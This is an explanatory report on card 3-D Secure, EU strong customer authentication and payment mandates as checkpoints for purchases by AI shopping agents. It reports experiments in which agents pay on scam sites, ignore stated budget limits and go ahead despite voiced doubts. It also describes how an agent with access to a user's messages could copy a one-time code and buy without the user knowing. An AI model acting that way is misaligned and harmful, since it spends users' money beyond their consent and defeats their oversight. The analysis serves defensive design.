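# Strong customer authentication and signed payment mandates as checkpoints for purchases by AI agents

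## How an online purchase becomes a commitment to pay

An AI shopping agent is a program, built around a large language model, that searches shops, fills baskets and places orders for a person. Because the agent can spend that person's money, banks, card networks and technology companies want purchases to include a checkpoint, a step outside the agent's control. The purchase or payment goes ahead only once the user, or a rule the user has signed, allows it. The checkpoint may be a code requested by a bank, a fingerprint scan on a phone, or a signed approval required by a payment firm.

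Some checkpoints for online purchases are older than shopping agents. Through 3-D Secure, the card industry's protocol, an online shop asks the customer's bank to check who is paying. Strong customer authentication (SCA), a legal requirement in the EU and the UK, requires the payer to give two independent proofs, drawn from something they know, something they have and something they are. Newer checkpoints include the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Under AP2, a user signs a mandate, a digital record of what an agent may buy or pay. The protocol's starting point is that today's payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website.

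A checkpoint helps the user most if it comes before the user is obliged to pay, but online purchases vary in when that obligation begins. An ordinary purchase, made without an agent, shows when it can begin.

### One purchase of 120 euros

A customer buys a pair of boots from an online shop for 120 euros, delivery included, and pays by card. Besides the customer and the shop (called the merchant), two banks take part. The issuer gave the customer the card and decides whether to approve each payment. The acquirer holds the merchant's account and, according to Stripe's *How payment transaction processing works*, handles the payment on the merchant's side. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets the rules.

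The customer owes nothing while the goods are in the basket, but checks may already be running. According to Visa's *Payer Authentication Developer Guide*, the shop collects data about the customer's device once the customer has typed in the card details. The data go to the card issuer through a hidden frame on the page, and the Buy button stays inactive for eight to ten seconds to give them time to arrive.

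Then the customer clicks Buy. Under *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the consumer rights directive, the shop must show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the customer orders, and must label the button "order with obligation to pay" or use equally clear words. Otherwise, the contract does not bind the consumer. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated this rule in its 2024 Conny judgment. Even with a correct button, the click is often only an offer to buy, and the customer owes the 120 euros once the shop accepts.

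The same click starts authentication, the check that the right person or credential is behind the payment. The issuer compares the order and device data with the customer's earlier purchases. If they match, the payment moves on and the customer sees nothing, which the industry calls the frictionless flow. If they do not match, the issuer presents a challenge, a small window on the checkout page that asks for a one-time password the issuer has sent by text message or email. Neither outcome changes what the customer owes. If a successfully authenticated payment later turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss instead of the merchant.

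The next step is issuer authorisation, in which the issuer approves or declines the payment. The merchant's request contains the card number, the expiry date and the amount, according to Increase, a company that sells banking and card infrastructure. The issuer checks the available funds or credit, the card's status and its own fraud rules, and answers at once. Approval places a hold on the 120 euros but moves no money, as the reference page *Card Network Processing* states explicitly. The customer can no longer spend the money elsewhere, but the shop has not received it.

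The merchant collects the money by capturing the payment, either immediately or when the boots leave the warehouse. Hello Clever's *how cards work*, a guide for merchants, uses these separate steps to explain why some businesses charge the card now and others later. The merchant sends its payments to the network in a clearing file, the network passes them on to the issuers, and the customer's issuer books 120 euros against the account. With a debit card, the money has then left the customer's account, while with a credit card, the customer owes it to the issuer and owes the merchant nothing more. Settlement, which moves the money from the issuer through the acquirer to the merchant, less fees, may take some days and doesn't change the customer's position.

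The customer can also get the money back through a refund or a chargeback. In a refund, the merchant returns it, for instance because the customer has used the right of withdrawal that EU law gives for most distance purchases. The customer often pays the return postage. In a chargeback, the customer complains to the issuer, which takes the 120 euros back from the merchant's side through the network. This reverses the payment but does not cancel the contract, so a shop that believes it sent the right boots can still ask the customer to pay.

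### The contract, the hold and the transfer

Three of these events determine how committed the customer is: the contract is formed, the issuer reserves the money, and the money is transferred. They can happen within a minute or over a week, and their order can vary.

When a customer becomes bound to pay depends largely on the shop's terms. Under the terms for Amazon's international store, the order is an offer, the order confirmation only acknowledges the order, and Amazon accepts the offer when it dispatches the product. In an older case reported by the legal news service Out-Law, Amazon relied on such a clause to cancel orders for a wrongly priced item, on the ground that no contract existed before dispatch, though Out-Law doubted whether the clause was properly part of the deal with the customers. Business Companion, a guidance site for UK traders, offers model wording under which the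 contract forms when the shop replies to accept the order, and the shop takes no payment before then. If a shop has no clear terms, the contract may form as soon as the confirmation page appears, according to SEQ Legal's *offer and acceptance online*. So a customer who orders on Monday may owe the price immediately at one shop but not until Thursday at another, even if both place the same hold on the card.

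A payment can become irrevocable before the order does. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, cites Article 80(2) of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), under which a payer cannot revoke a payment initiated by or through the payee, as card payments normally are, after giving the payee consent to it. At the shop that accepts on Thursday, the customer may be able to cancel the order on Tuesday, but only through the shop, because the bank will no longer revoke the payment. PSD2 still applies. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reported in November that its successors were awaiting adoption by the European Parliament.

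The point of financial commitment is the moment after which the user owes money or can't back out without expense or effort. For the boots, this is normally the contract. If the shop captures the payment before it accepts the order, the point of commitment is the transfer instead, because the customer then has to pursue a refund. The hold alone does not create a debt, since it lapses if the shop never captures the payment, but it noticeably limits what a customer with 130 euros in the account can spend. Some purchases, such as a hotel room payable on arrival or a free trial that turns into a subscription, can bind the customer before anyone has asked for a payment.

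### Authentication, issuer authorisation and payer consent

Three different approvals in a payment have similar names. Authentication checks whether the right person or credential is behind the payment. Issuer authorisation is the issuer's decision on whether to pay. Payer consent is the payer's legal agreement to the payment. In EU law, consent determines whether a payment counts as authorised, so an issuer can authorise a payment that is legally unauthorised. The payer gives consent in the form agreed with the issuer, and may give it through the shop.

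Consent, authentication and issuer authorisation can each occur without the others. A thief with the customer's phone and PIN may pass authentication and get the issuer's approval for a payment the customer never agreed to. A customer with too little money in the account may consent and authenticate, and still have the payment declined by the issuer. If a payment is exempt from SCA, for instance because the amount is low, the customer can consent and the issuer can authorise it without authentication.

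The law distinguishes authentication from consent. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the issuer must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove consent. Without consent, the issuer owes the customer a refund by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. If an agent pays with a card that the user has entrusted to it, the credential is genuine, but that gives the issuer little evidence of whether the user wanted the particular purchase.

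### Why the marker has to lie outside the agent

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is not yet safe to do without these checkpoints and rely on an agent to stop by itself before it commits the user to pay.

Misleading pages cause some of the trouble. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary errands on them. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. Agents built on six models, mostly fast and cheap ones, completed the payment or other final step on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. In 45% of those failures, the agent had already written down a risk specific to the site. One agent questioned a 150-dollar rental deposit to a private owner, which according to the page would not count towards the rent, and then sent it. Agents that voiced a concern and went ahead mostly gave the user's request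 as the reason (317 of 354 cases), and some took a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee.

Lawful shops can also mislead through dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make an agent easier to manipulate.

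Agents also make mistakes when the pages are truthful. In the tasks in *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one screen states a fact about a person, another states a fact about a booking, and only the two together show that the booking would do harm. Open-weight models and several commercial flagships confirmed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. In a variant that bears directly on shopping, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget or entitlement limits, such as a cap of 250 pounds on a tour, and showed them only on screen. A DeepSeek model broke these limits in every run without extended reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it. When the user stated the limit in the instruction, the model still broke it in 61.0% of runs without extended reasoning and 38.5% with it.

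Reminding the agent helps only a little. Wu and colleagues told their agents that the payments were real and irreversible, and the share of successful scams fell by one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues stopped a DeepSeek model on the review page, one click before the booking, and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This reduced the rate of harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) had already described the pattern in older models in *Just Do It!?*. GPT-4.1, for example, reasoned correctly that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, but uploaded them anyway.

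However, a one-sentence warning about scams in the user's request cut successful deception in *ScamWorld* by 24 points. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 97% of the scam sites, so a second model that inspects the purchase separately might catch much of what the shopping agent misses. The Anthropic and OpenAI models that Zhou and colleagues tested confirmed harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of those five configurations also completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless bookings. Better models will narrow this trade-off between blocking harmful purchases and completing harmless ones. Until they eliminate it, developers have to assume that some mistakes will pass without any sign from the agent, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an agent that proceeds silently gives people no chance to step in.

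If the bank, the phone or the payment protocol signalled that the next step binds the user to pay, the developer could make the agent stop there, whatever it had concluded from the page. This would work only if the signal were reliable.

### Four questions, three failures

Four questions test whether a checkpoint can do this job.

1. Does it always appear? If the issuer approves the boots through the frictionless flow, the customer sees nothing, and neither does a developer who was waiting for a prompt.
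2. Does it appear before the commitment? A card challenge comes after the click on Buy. That is early enough at a shop which accepts the order on dispatch, and too late at one where the click already concludes the contract.
3. Does it show what the user is committing to? An amount and a shop's name do not reveal the size of the boots, or a renewal clause.
4. Can the agent pass it alone? A one-time password that arrives by email is no obstacle to an agent with access to the user's inbox.

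EU law requires a plainly worded order button before an order is placed. In its 2022 Fuhrmann-2 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union also required the essential information about the contract to appear directly before the button. A compliant button does well on the first three questions, but it still falls short as a marker because it is on the merchant's page and an agent can click it as easily as any other button.

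Checkpoints can fail the user in three ways. First, the user can become committed without any checkpoint, as when an agent reserves a hotel room and a cancellation fee starts to apply, though no bank has had a reason to ask the user for approval. Second, the user can approve a purchase that never goes through, as when a customer enters the passcode and the shop then cancels the order because it had the price wrong. Prompts that lead to no purchase probably teach people to approve without reading. Third, the user can approve something they did not want. The prompt may appear at the right time and show "120 euros" and the name of the right shop, but the user may still be approving boots that are two sizes too small.

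## 3-D Secure: the card issuer's check on an online payment

3-D Secure (3DS) lets an online shop ask the card issuer to check the customer's identity before deciding whether to approve the payment. In a physical shop, the card and its PIN give the issuer some evidence of who is paying, but online the issuer receives a card number that anyone could have typed. Customers usually see 3DS under a card network's brand name, such as Visa Secure or Mastercard Identity Check.

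The "3-D" stands for three domains, which Transaction Intelligence's *The Trust Triangle Evolution* (2025) lists as issuer, acquirer and interoperability. The issuer domain contains the access control server, which evaluates each request for the bank. The acquirer domain consists of the shop and its acquirer. The interoperability domain connects the two through directory servers, which the card networks run to route each message to the right issuer.

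The protocol dates from 1999. Its first version put many customers off by sending them from the shop to a page where the issuer asked for a password. Dewald Nolte, whose company Entersekt sells 3DS software, told the payments news site PYMNTS in 2024 that shoppers sometimes abandoned as many as half of these purchases. The second version, EMV 3DS, gives the issuer far more data about the customer's device, so the issuer can often decide without asking the customer anything. A small window on the shop's page has replaced the full-page redirect. The first version went out of use on 15 October 2022, according to Visa's *PSD2 SCA for Remote Electronic Transactions Implementation Guide* (2023).

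### From the shop's request to the issuer's answer

For a purchase in a web browser, Visa's developer guide breaks the exchange into these steps:

1. The customer types in the card details. The card number identifies the issuer, which sends the shop an access token and an address for the device data.
2. The shop posts the device data to that address. Once the issuer confirms that the collection has ended, the Buy button becomes active.
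3. The customer clicks Buy, and the shop sends the issuer an authentication request.
4. The issuer's risk software compares the request with the cardholder's earlier purchases. It either accepts the request, which is the frictionless flow, or calls for a challenge.
5. In a challenge, the shop opens a visible frame on its page, and the issuer fills it. The customer chooses text message or email, receives a passcode and types it in. The shop then asks the issuer for the final result.
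6. After a success, the shop attaches the proof to its request for issuer authorisation. After a failure, it asks the customer for another card.

The request in step 3 describes the payment, the payer and the device. EMVCo, the consortium of card networks that publishes the specification, lists the amount, the currency, and the date and time among its fields, and the shop adds the billing and delivery addresses. In a shopping app, a software component also collects data about the device, which EMVCo says may help the issuer choose a suitable challenge. Arcot (2026), a Broadcom business that handles 3DS for card issuers, says the protocol can carry more than 150 data points per payment. This information helps the issuer judge who is paying and from where, but there is no standard field for the size of the boots.

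The proof in step 6 is mainly a cryptographic value, the CAVV (Cardholder Authentication Verification Value), sent with outcome codes and a transaction identifier. The part of the issuing bank that decides on payments uses it to confirm that the authentication took place. The issuer can still decline the payment after accepting the person in step 4.

If no challenge appears, the issuer may have recognised the customer, or there may have been no check at all. Visa's guide warns shops that a request also passes without a challenge when the issuer doesn't take part in 3DS, and tells them to read the returned codes to see which case applies. The customer, or an agent looking at the same page, can't tell.

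### Who bears the loss from fraud

Merchants use 3DS partly because of the liability shift, which means the issuer bears the loss instead of them if an authenticated payment proves fraudulent. Visa's 2023 guide specifies that this protection covers only chargebacks for fraud. If a customer disputes a payment because the wrong boots arrived, 3DS does not move that loss to the issuer.

Two kinds of payment look the same to the customer as a frictionless one but leave the loss with the merchant. In the first, the merchant asks for an exemption from strong customer authentication (SCA), the legal duty that drives most European use of 3DS, and the issuer grants it. In the second, called data-only, the merchant sends the issuer the usual data over the 3DS channel, but the issuer cannot respond with a challenge.

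Where no law requires the check, many shops leave 3DS out because it can reduce sales even when the customer notices nothing. *The truth about 3DS and conversion* (Batra and Blujdea, 2026), a talk by two managers at the payment company Stripe, describes a 2024 experiment in the United States in which Stripe requested 3DS on a set of payments for selected businesses. Issuers approved nearly all the requests without a challenge, and one major bank challenged nobody. Yet the share of purchases that went through fell from 87% to 82%.

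The speakers' explanation is that American shops had long sent only their doubtful payments through 3DS, so issuers learned to treat a 3DS request as a warning and declined more of these payments at issuer authorisation. The liability shift gives issuers another reason to decline, since an issuer that authenticates a doubtful payment and then approves it takes on the risk. Because few payments went through 3DS, American issuers also had little reason to build better challenges, and the poor challenges kept shops away. Stripe sells software for deciding when to use 3DS, but an experiment showing that 3DS lost sales does not obviously promote that software.

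The decision to use 3DS has moved away from the user. For each payment, Stripe's current software estimates the expected net profit of about 20 possible routes, some with 3DS and some without, and picks the most profitable one that complies with the law. The calculation includes the seller's margin, network fees, the likelihood of fraud and the chance that the customer gives up. In an unregulated market, whether a buyer sees a prompt may therefore depend on the seller's profit on the item.

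### How often shops use 3DS and issuers challenge

In 2024, PYMNTS reported that 3DS covered about 3% of online card payments in the United States. In an April 2026 podcast from the consultancy Glenbrook, *Modern Authentication and the Impact on Payments Cost and Performance*, Uriarte (2026) suggested "sub-3%" to his guests from Stripe and Entersekt, who neither confirmed nor corrected it. Even if issuers challenged half of 3DS payments, fewer than 2% of American online card payments would produce a 3DS prompt.

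Use of 3-D Secure (3DS) is rising, but mostly in ways the customer doesn't see. Since April 2026, Visa has cut its interchange fee, which the merchant's side pays the issuer, by 0.05% of the purchase for eligible American merchants who send certain data over 3DS. The discount doesn't require a challenge, and the programme doesn't shift liability. Arcot reports that American 3DS volumes grew strongly in the second half of 2025 and attributes the growth largely to data-only requests.

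3DS handles far more payments where it is mandatory. Batra said on the podcast that France now wants authentication requests for almost all payments that cardholders start themselves. Japan made 3DS mandatory in April 2025, and *The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea, reports that the number of payments going through it quadrupled. Issuers let 60% of them through without a challenge.

The most recent figures for challenges come from Arcot's network, which handled about 224 million requests in February 2026. Issuers challenged 39.1% of requests, down from 40.8% a year earlier, and approved 58.5% without a challenge. *Global drop in frictionless authentication* (2025), by the fraud-prevention company Ravelin, reported almost the same frictionless rate, 58% worldwide, with 62% in Europe and 54% in North America, but found that the rate had fallen in 76% of countries. The two companies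 see different shops and banks over different periods, so the direction of the trend is uncertain. The level is more certain, since both companies found that more than half of requests pass without the customer doing anything.

The challenge rate also depends heavily on the country. Batra and Blujdea found that French issuers challenged customers about twice as often as issuers in the rest of the European Economic Area, and three times as often as British ones. The card networks want fewer challenges everywhere, and Nolte said on the podcast that some of their guidelines recommend approving at least 80% of transactions without one. That would make a challenge an even less frequent sign of a purchase.

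3DS is still a useful defence against stolen cards. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of France's Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement put fraud at 0.124% of the value of online card payments in 2025, down from 0.155% in 2024 and about half the 2020 rate. The observatory attributes part of the fall to its campaign against remote card payments that bypass 3DS. But fraud that manipulates the victim has doubled its share of all French payment fraud in four years, to just over 40% of the total value in 2025. Checking the payer's identity offers less protection against this kind of fraud, because the genuine payer has been persuaded to make the payment.

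### Requests with no cardholder present

Some payments happen when the customer is not at the checkout, such as those for the second month of a subscription or the second parcel of a split order. For these, the merchant can start an EMV 3DS request itself, called a requester-initiated (3RI) request. Visa Acceptance's *Merchant Initiated Transactions (3RI)* explains that the merchant can obtain a new CAVV for each later payment by keeping the payment data from the first purchase. The issuer can accept or refuse the request but, according to CardinalCommerce's *3RI Indicator Values*, cannot respond with a challenge.

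When a customer sets up a subscription, the issuer's access control server returns transaction identifiers for that authentication. The merchant stores them and includes at least one in each later 3RI request, so that the issuer can look up the original authentication. EMVCo's fields for such payments also include the recurring amount, the minimum number of days between payments, the expiry date and, for instalments, the maximum number of payments.

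If the issuer challenges the first payment, it uses these subscription fields to decide what to show the user. A customer signing up for a free trial could then see the price and date of the first full payment, provided that the shop sent them. The user sees no 3DS prompt for later payments under the arrangement.

In *Delegated authentication*, Nolte proposes extending this mechanism to agents. In his example, a concert-goer approves a mandate in advance, specifying the performer, date, price and location. When the agent finds tickets, a 3RI request refers to that mandate, and the issuer clears the payment without asking the concert-goer again. But a reference number shows only that an earlier approval exists. To check that the tickets match the mandate, the issuer would also need its terms and a reliable description of the tickets. EMVCo's fields for recurring payments cover amounts and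 dates, but not performers.

A 3RI request also carries an indicator of its purpose. Cybersource, a payment services provider, lists eleven values, including recurring payment, instalment, split or delayed shipment, top-up and telephone order. Value 11, "other payment", has been available since version 2.2 of the protocol, and a merchant could use it today to label an agent's purchase.

Berryman (2026) points out in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that the label proves very little, because it records only what the requester says the payment is. A shop could put 11 on a purchase that no user had asked for, and the issuer would see the same number. The label also doesn't determine whether the law treats the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, the question Berryman's post addresses.

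Payments without the cardholder present are also riskier. In France in 2025, fraud accounted for 222 euros of every 100,000 euros paid in merchant-initiated card payments, compared with 124 euros for online card payments. The gap was wider in 2024, when the merchant-initiated figure was 314 euros. These figures cover merchant-initiated payments in general and do not count 3RI payments separately.

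### Commitment without a prompt, and prompts without a purchase

A developer might tell a shopping agent to stop and fetch the user whenever a 3DS challenge appears. If the agent orders the boots from the user's own laptop and the issuer recognises the device, no challenge appears and the next page is an order confirmation. The agent has not stopped, and at some shops the user now owes the price. On Arcot's figures, this would happen in more than half of 3DS purchases. It would also happen in every purchase that skips 3DS.

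If a challenge does appear, refusing it will usually stop the payment but may not cancel the order. At a shop where the click has already formed the contract, the user may still have to cancel it separately.

A 3DS challenge can also occur without a completed purchase. The issuer may decline the payment after the customer passes the challenge, or a shop may use 3DS when a customer stores a card for later without buying anything.

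Sometimes the result of the authentication never reaches the merchant. The customer approves the purchase in a bank's app, closes it and assumes that the order has gone through, but the browser tab with the shop's page has failed in the meantime. Entersekt, which sells a fix for this problem, measured it in figures that ITWeb published in October 2026. Over seven days, its software delivered results that would otherwise have been lost for about 3% of authenticated transactions, worth about 423,000 dollars. According to a footnote, the measurements come from deployments in the United States, and the sum represents payments that could continue, not confirmed purchases. The rate may be lower at other banks and shops, and Entersekt has little reason to understate the problem.

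If the authentication result is lost after the user approves a 120-euro payment for boots, the agent sees an error page and may reasonably try again. The user can then get a second prompt for the same boots, with no simple way to tell whether it replaces the first payment or adds to it.

### A browser agent at the challenge

A browser agent uses the shop's page much as a person would, reading the screen, clicking and typing. If the issuer challenges the payment, its frame offers to send a code by text message or email, then shows a box for entering it. An agent that can't read the user's texts or email has to ask the user for the code. The user then learns that a payment is under way and, if the bank's message includes the amount and the shop, can check them before passing on the code.

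An agent that can read either channel can copy the code and finish the purchase without the user knowing about the challenge. The issuer records a successful authentication, the merchant receives the proof, and the fraud loss shifts to the issuer. If the user later disputes the payment, the bank's records will show that someone entered the right code. That proves only that someone could open the cardholder's messages, although the challenge was meant to show that the cardholder was present.

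How often an agent could do this depends on the country. In the United States, according to Stripe's figures, over half of challenges use a code sent by text message and 24% use biometrics, such as a fingerprint or face scan. In France, 80% use biometrics and 6% use a one-time code. In the United Kingdom, cardholders answer over 75% of challenges in a bank app, mostly with biometrics, and a browser agent does not normally control the device that runs the app.

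The agent's set-up probably affects whether a challenge appears. An agent running in the user's usual browser sends the issuer familiar device data, which makes the frictionless flow more likely. An agent running on a remote server looks like a new device, which is one of Visa's examples of what triggers a challenge. The issuer's software would then ask for the user most often when the agent runs somewhere unfamiliar, whether or not the purchase was sensible.

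When someone in the Stripe audience asked about agents, Batra said that 3DS, for payments the cardholder starts, rests on the assumption that the cardholder takes part in the checkout. Agents break that assumption, he said. He expects more use of decoupled authentication, an existing option in which the issuer contacts the cardholder separately from the shop's page. That would keep the code box out of the agent's browser and could give the user more time to respond. Even when people shop for themselves, about one challenge in five on Arcot's network fails, and timeouts cause 55.4% of the failures. Agents that reach the checkout while their users are asleep will add to these failures.

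## Strong customer authentication under current EU law

European card issuers challenge online payments mainly because the law obliges them to authenticate the payer. Article 97 of PSD2, the second Payment Services Directive, requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer opens a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that may carry a risk of fraud or abuse. The duty falls on the bank or payment firm that holds the payer's account or issued the card. For online card payments, the shop and the issuer use 3-D Secure to exchange the data needed for the check. The Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace much of PSD2, will probably not apply before November 2028, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

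*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for strong customer authentication. It defines a valid authentication and lists the cases in which a provider may leave it out.

### Two proofs, one amount and one payee

The law recognises three kinds of proof: knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The payer must give two proofs of different kinds, so two passwords are not enough. The number and security code printed on a card count as neither knowledge nor possession, so an agent that holds only the user's card details can't complete SCA.

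The proofs must also be independent, so that breaking one does not weaken the other. The European Commission singled out phones and tablets because a person may use one device both to start a payment and to authenticate it. Shopping agents raise the same difficulty. If a bank asks for a password and a code sent by text message, an agent that can open the user's password manager and messages can supply both. The password is then no longer something only the user knows. The bank must keep the proofs independent, but it usually can't see which software the user has given access to them.

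When authentication succeeds, it produces an authentication code, such as a one-time password or a digital signature, which the provider may accept only once. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the provider must block further attempts temporarily or permanently, so an agent that keeps guessing can lock the user out.

Online payments also require dynamic linking. The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee. If the customer approves 120 euros for boots and the shop then adds 15 euros for express delivery, the issuer can't accept the old code for 135 euros.

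Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. The order can change from size 43 boots to size 41, or the delivery date from Friday to next month, and the authentication code remains valid. On a marketplace that collects the money itself, an agent could switch to another seller at the same price. The final price may also be unknown when the user approves the payment, as with groceries that the shop weighs while packing. The code then covers the maximum the user has agreed to, such as 150 euros.

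### The exemptions that matter for shopping

The European Commission based the exemptions from strong customer authentication (SCA) on the level of risk, the amount, whether the payment recurs, and the channel the payer uses. A provider may always apply SCA even when a payment is exempt. It has some reason to do so, because providers that skip SCA assume liability for any unauthorised payments, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

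Under the European Commission's wording, online payments of up to 30 euros can go through without SCA if the user's previous online payments since the last SCA either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. If a user's agent places a series of 28-euro orders and the bank applies the 100-euro limit, the first four can pass, because the three before the fourth total 84 euros. Before the fifth, the total is 112 euros, so the bank must require SCA unless another exemption applies, even though the fifth order is no different from the first four.

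If their bank offers the service, users can also add shops to a list of trusted beneficiaries. The bank applies SCA when the user creates or changes the list, and may then skip it for payments of any amount to those shops. If a user lists a coffee merchant to make a monthly order easier, an agent could also buy a 900-euro espresso machine there without a prompt. The user's only prompt would have come when adding the merchant, separately from any purchase.

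The recurring-payment exemption is narrower. It covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but the provider must still apply SCA when the payer sets up or changes the series and for the first payment. A magazine subscription at 12 euros a month qualifies. If the price rises to 14 euros, the provider has to authenticate the payer again. In many subscriptions, the later payments fall outside the SCA requirement altogether because the seller, not the payer, triggers them.

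The largest exemption for online shopping is for low-risk payments, which the industry calls transaction risk analysis. The provider must analyse the payment in real time and find no warning sign, such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware, a known fraud pattern or a suspicious location. The payment must also be below a ceiling that depends on how much fraud the provider has had:

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
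|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The transaction risk analysis exemption is never available for payments above 500 euros. A provider calculates its fraud rate for each type of online payment by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type, with or without SCA, over a rolling period of 90 days. A provider with one billion euros of online card payments in that period, including 500,000 euros of fraudulent ones, has a rate of 0.05%. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors check the method and the reported rates at least once a year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and then at least every three years.

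The lowest reference rates are hard to reach. The EBA and ECB put fraud at 0.091% of the value of all online card payments in 2024. A provider with that rate could use the exemption only up to 100 euros, although providers may calculate their own rates from a slightly different set of payments.

### Four payments through one provider

Suppose the customer's card issuer has a card fraud rate of 0.05%. Because that is between 0.01% and 0.06%, the issuer's ceiling for low-risk payments is 250 euros. The customer makes four online purchases from shops in the EU. None of the shops is on a trusted list, and none of the purchases is part of a recurring series.

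| Payment | Must the issuer ask the user? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 28 euros | No. It may leave the user unasked as a low-value payment or, once the running limit is used up, as a low-risk one. | The issuer |
| 90 euros | Not if its risk analysis finds nothing suspicious. It may ask anyway. | The issuer, after the analysis |
| 240 euros | Not if its risk analysis finds nothing suspicious. It may ask anyway. | The issuer, after the analysis |
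| 600 euros | Yes. The amount is above every ceiling. | The law |

Even the 28-euro payment requires SCA if the running limit is used up and the issuer's software flags the payment as suspicious. The 600-euro payment could go through without SCA if the customer had already put the shop on a trusted list.

Whether the 240-euro payment requires SCA depends on fraud in other customers' payments. If the issuer's fraud rate rose to 0.07% and stayed there for two consecutive quarters, the issuer would have to stop using the exemption for payments between 100 and 250 euros. The customer would then get a prompt for the 240-euro purchase, even though nothing about the customer or the purchase had changed. The 90-euro purchase could still go through without a prompt. At an issuer with a rate of 0.14%, the 90-euro payment would require SCA too.

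The shop's acquirer can also request the low-risk exemption, based on its own fraud rate. An acquirer with a fraud rate of 0.05% could therefore request it for the 240-euro payment even if the customer's issuer had too much fraud to use it at that amount. The issuer can still insist on SCA. The user has no direct say beyond choosing which shops to trust, and the user's agent has none.

### Payments outside the rule

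Some payments need no exemption because Article 97 doesn't cover them. The most common in shopping are merchant-initiated transactions, which the seller triggers under an earlier agreement with the payer, such as a phone bill that varies from month to month or a hotel's charge to a guest who never arrived. The payer goes through SCA when giving the seller this permission, but not when the seller later takes the money, however large the amount. Merchant-initiated payments made up 22% of the online card payments without SCA in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB.

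Telephone and mail orders are also outside the rule because the payer gives the card details by voice or on paper and does not start the payment electronically. If an agent phones a restaurant and reads out a card number to book a table, that payment would presumably be outside the rule too.

The third gap is that SCA may not be mandatory if either the payer's or the shop's provider is outside the European Economic Area (EEA). A customer in Lyon whose agent buys boots from a shop in the United States can be charged without SCA, even though the same purchase from a shop in Milan would have required it. Even if the issuer wants to authenticate the customer, it depends on the foreign shop to send it a request.

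The number of payments that legitimately fall outside the rule is uncertain. Providers gave "other" reasons for 26% of the online card payments they let through without SCA in 2024. The EBA and ECB consider this share high, especially because telephone and mail orders should not be in that category, and want to know whether providers have applied the law correctly. Some shoppers may not be asked to authenticate because a provider has misread the rule.

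### How many payments receive SCA

In 2024, payment providers in the EEA applied strong customer authentication to 77% of the value of credit transfers and 64% of the value of card payments. They applied it to only 40% of card payments by number, because small payments are more often exempt.

That 40% is a poor guide to online shopping because it includes in-person payments, where tapping a card without a PIN is now normal. Contactless payments made up 79% of in-person card payments without SCA. The EBA and ECB do not publish the share of online card payments that receive SCA, but they do report the reasons for omitting it. The low-risk exemption accounts for 29% of online card payments without SCA, ahead of merchant-initiated payments and the doubtful "other" group.

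Providers use the low-risk exemption much less often for credit transfers than for card payments. They skip SCA on transfers mostly for payments between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, neither of which has much to do with shopping. An agent that pays by bank transfer would therefore probably face SCA more often than one that pays by card.

### Fraud with and without SCA

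In 2024, card payments within the EEA without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it, by both value and number. For payments to shops whose provider was outside the EEA, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. The overall card fraud rate by value was 17 times higher for payments leaving the EEA than for domestic ones.

The rates also differ between the reasons for skipping SCA. The EBA and ECB give these figures for online card payments in the second half of 2024:

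| Reason for no SCA | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiary | 0.02% |
| Low risk | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant-initiated | 0.12% |
| Recurring, same amount | 0.13% |
| Other | 0.16% |

Payments that providers had judged to be low-risk had almost as high a fraud rate as online card payments overall, which averaged 0.091% over the whole year. That average includes payments to shops outside the EEA, where fraud is far more common, so the low-risk payments may be no safer than ordinary online purchases within the EEA. The average fraudulent card payment was 76 euros, about twice the average card payment but still below the lowest ceiling for the low-risk exemption. The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters keep amounts small to avoid SCA and detection.

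Payments made under trusted lists have the best fraud record, but this is recent. Their fraud rate was 0.19% in the second half of 2022 and fell almost continuously to 0.02%. The EBA and ECB do not explain the fall.

The ratio of two to one does not isolate the effect of SCA, because the groups differ in too many other ways. Providers choose which payments to exempt, and they try to exempt the safe ones. Among credit transfers, payments with SCA had more fraud than those without. The EBA and ECB attribute this to selection, because providers apply SCA to the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go to the payer's own accounts. The same selection among card payments would make SCA look less effective than it is.

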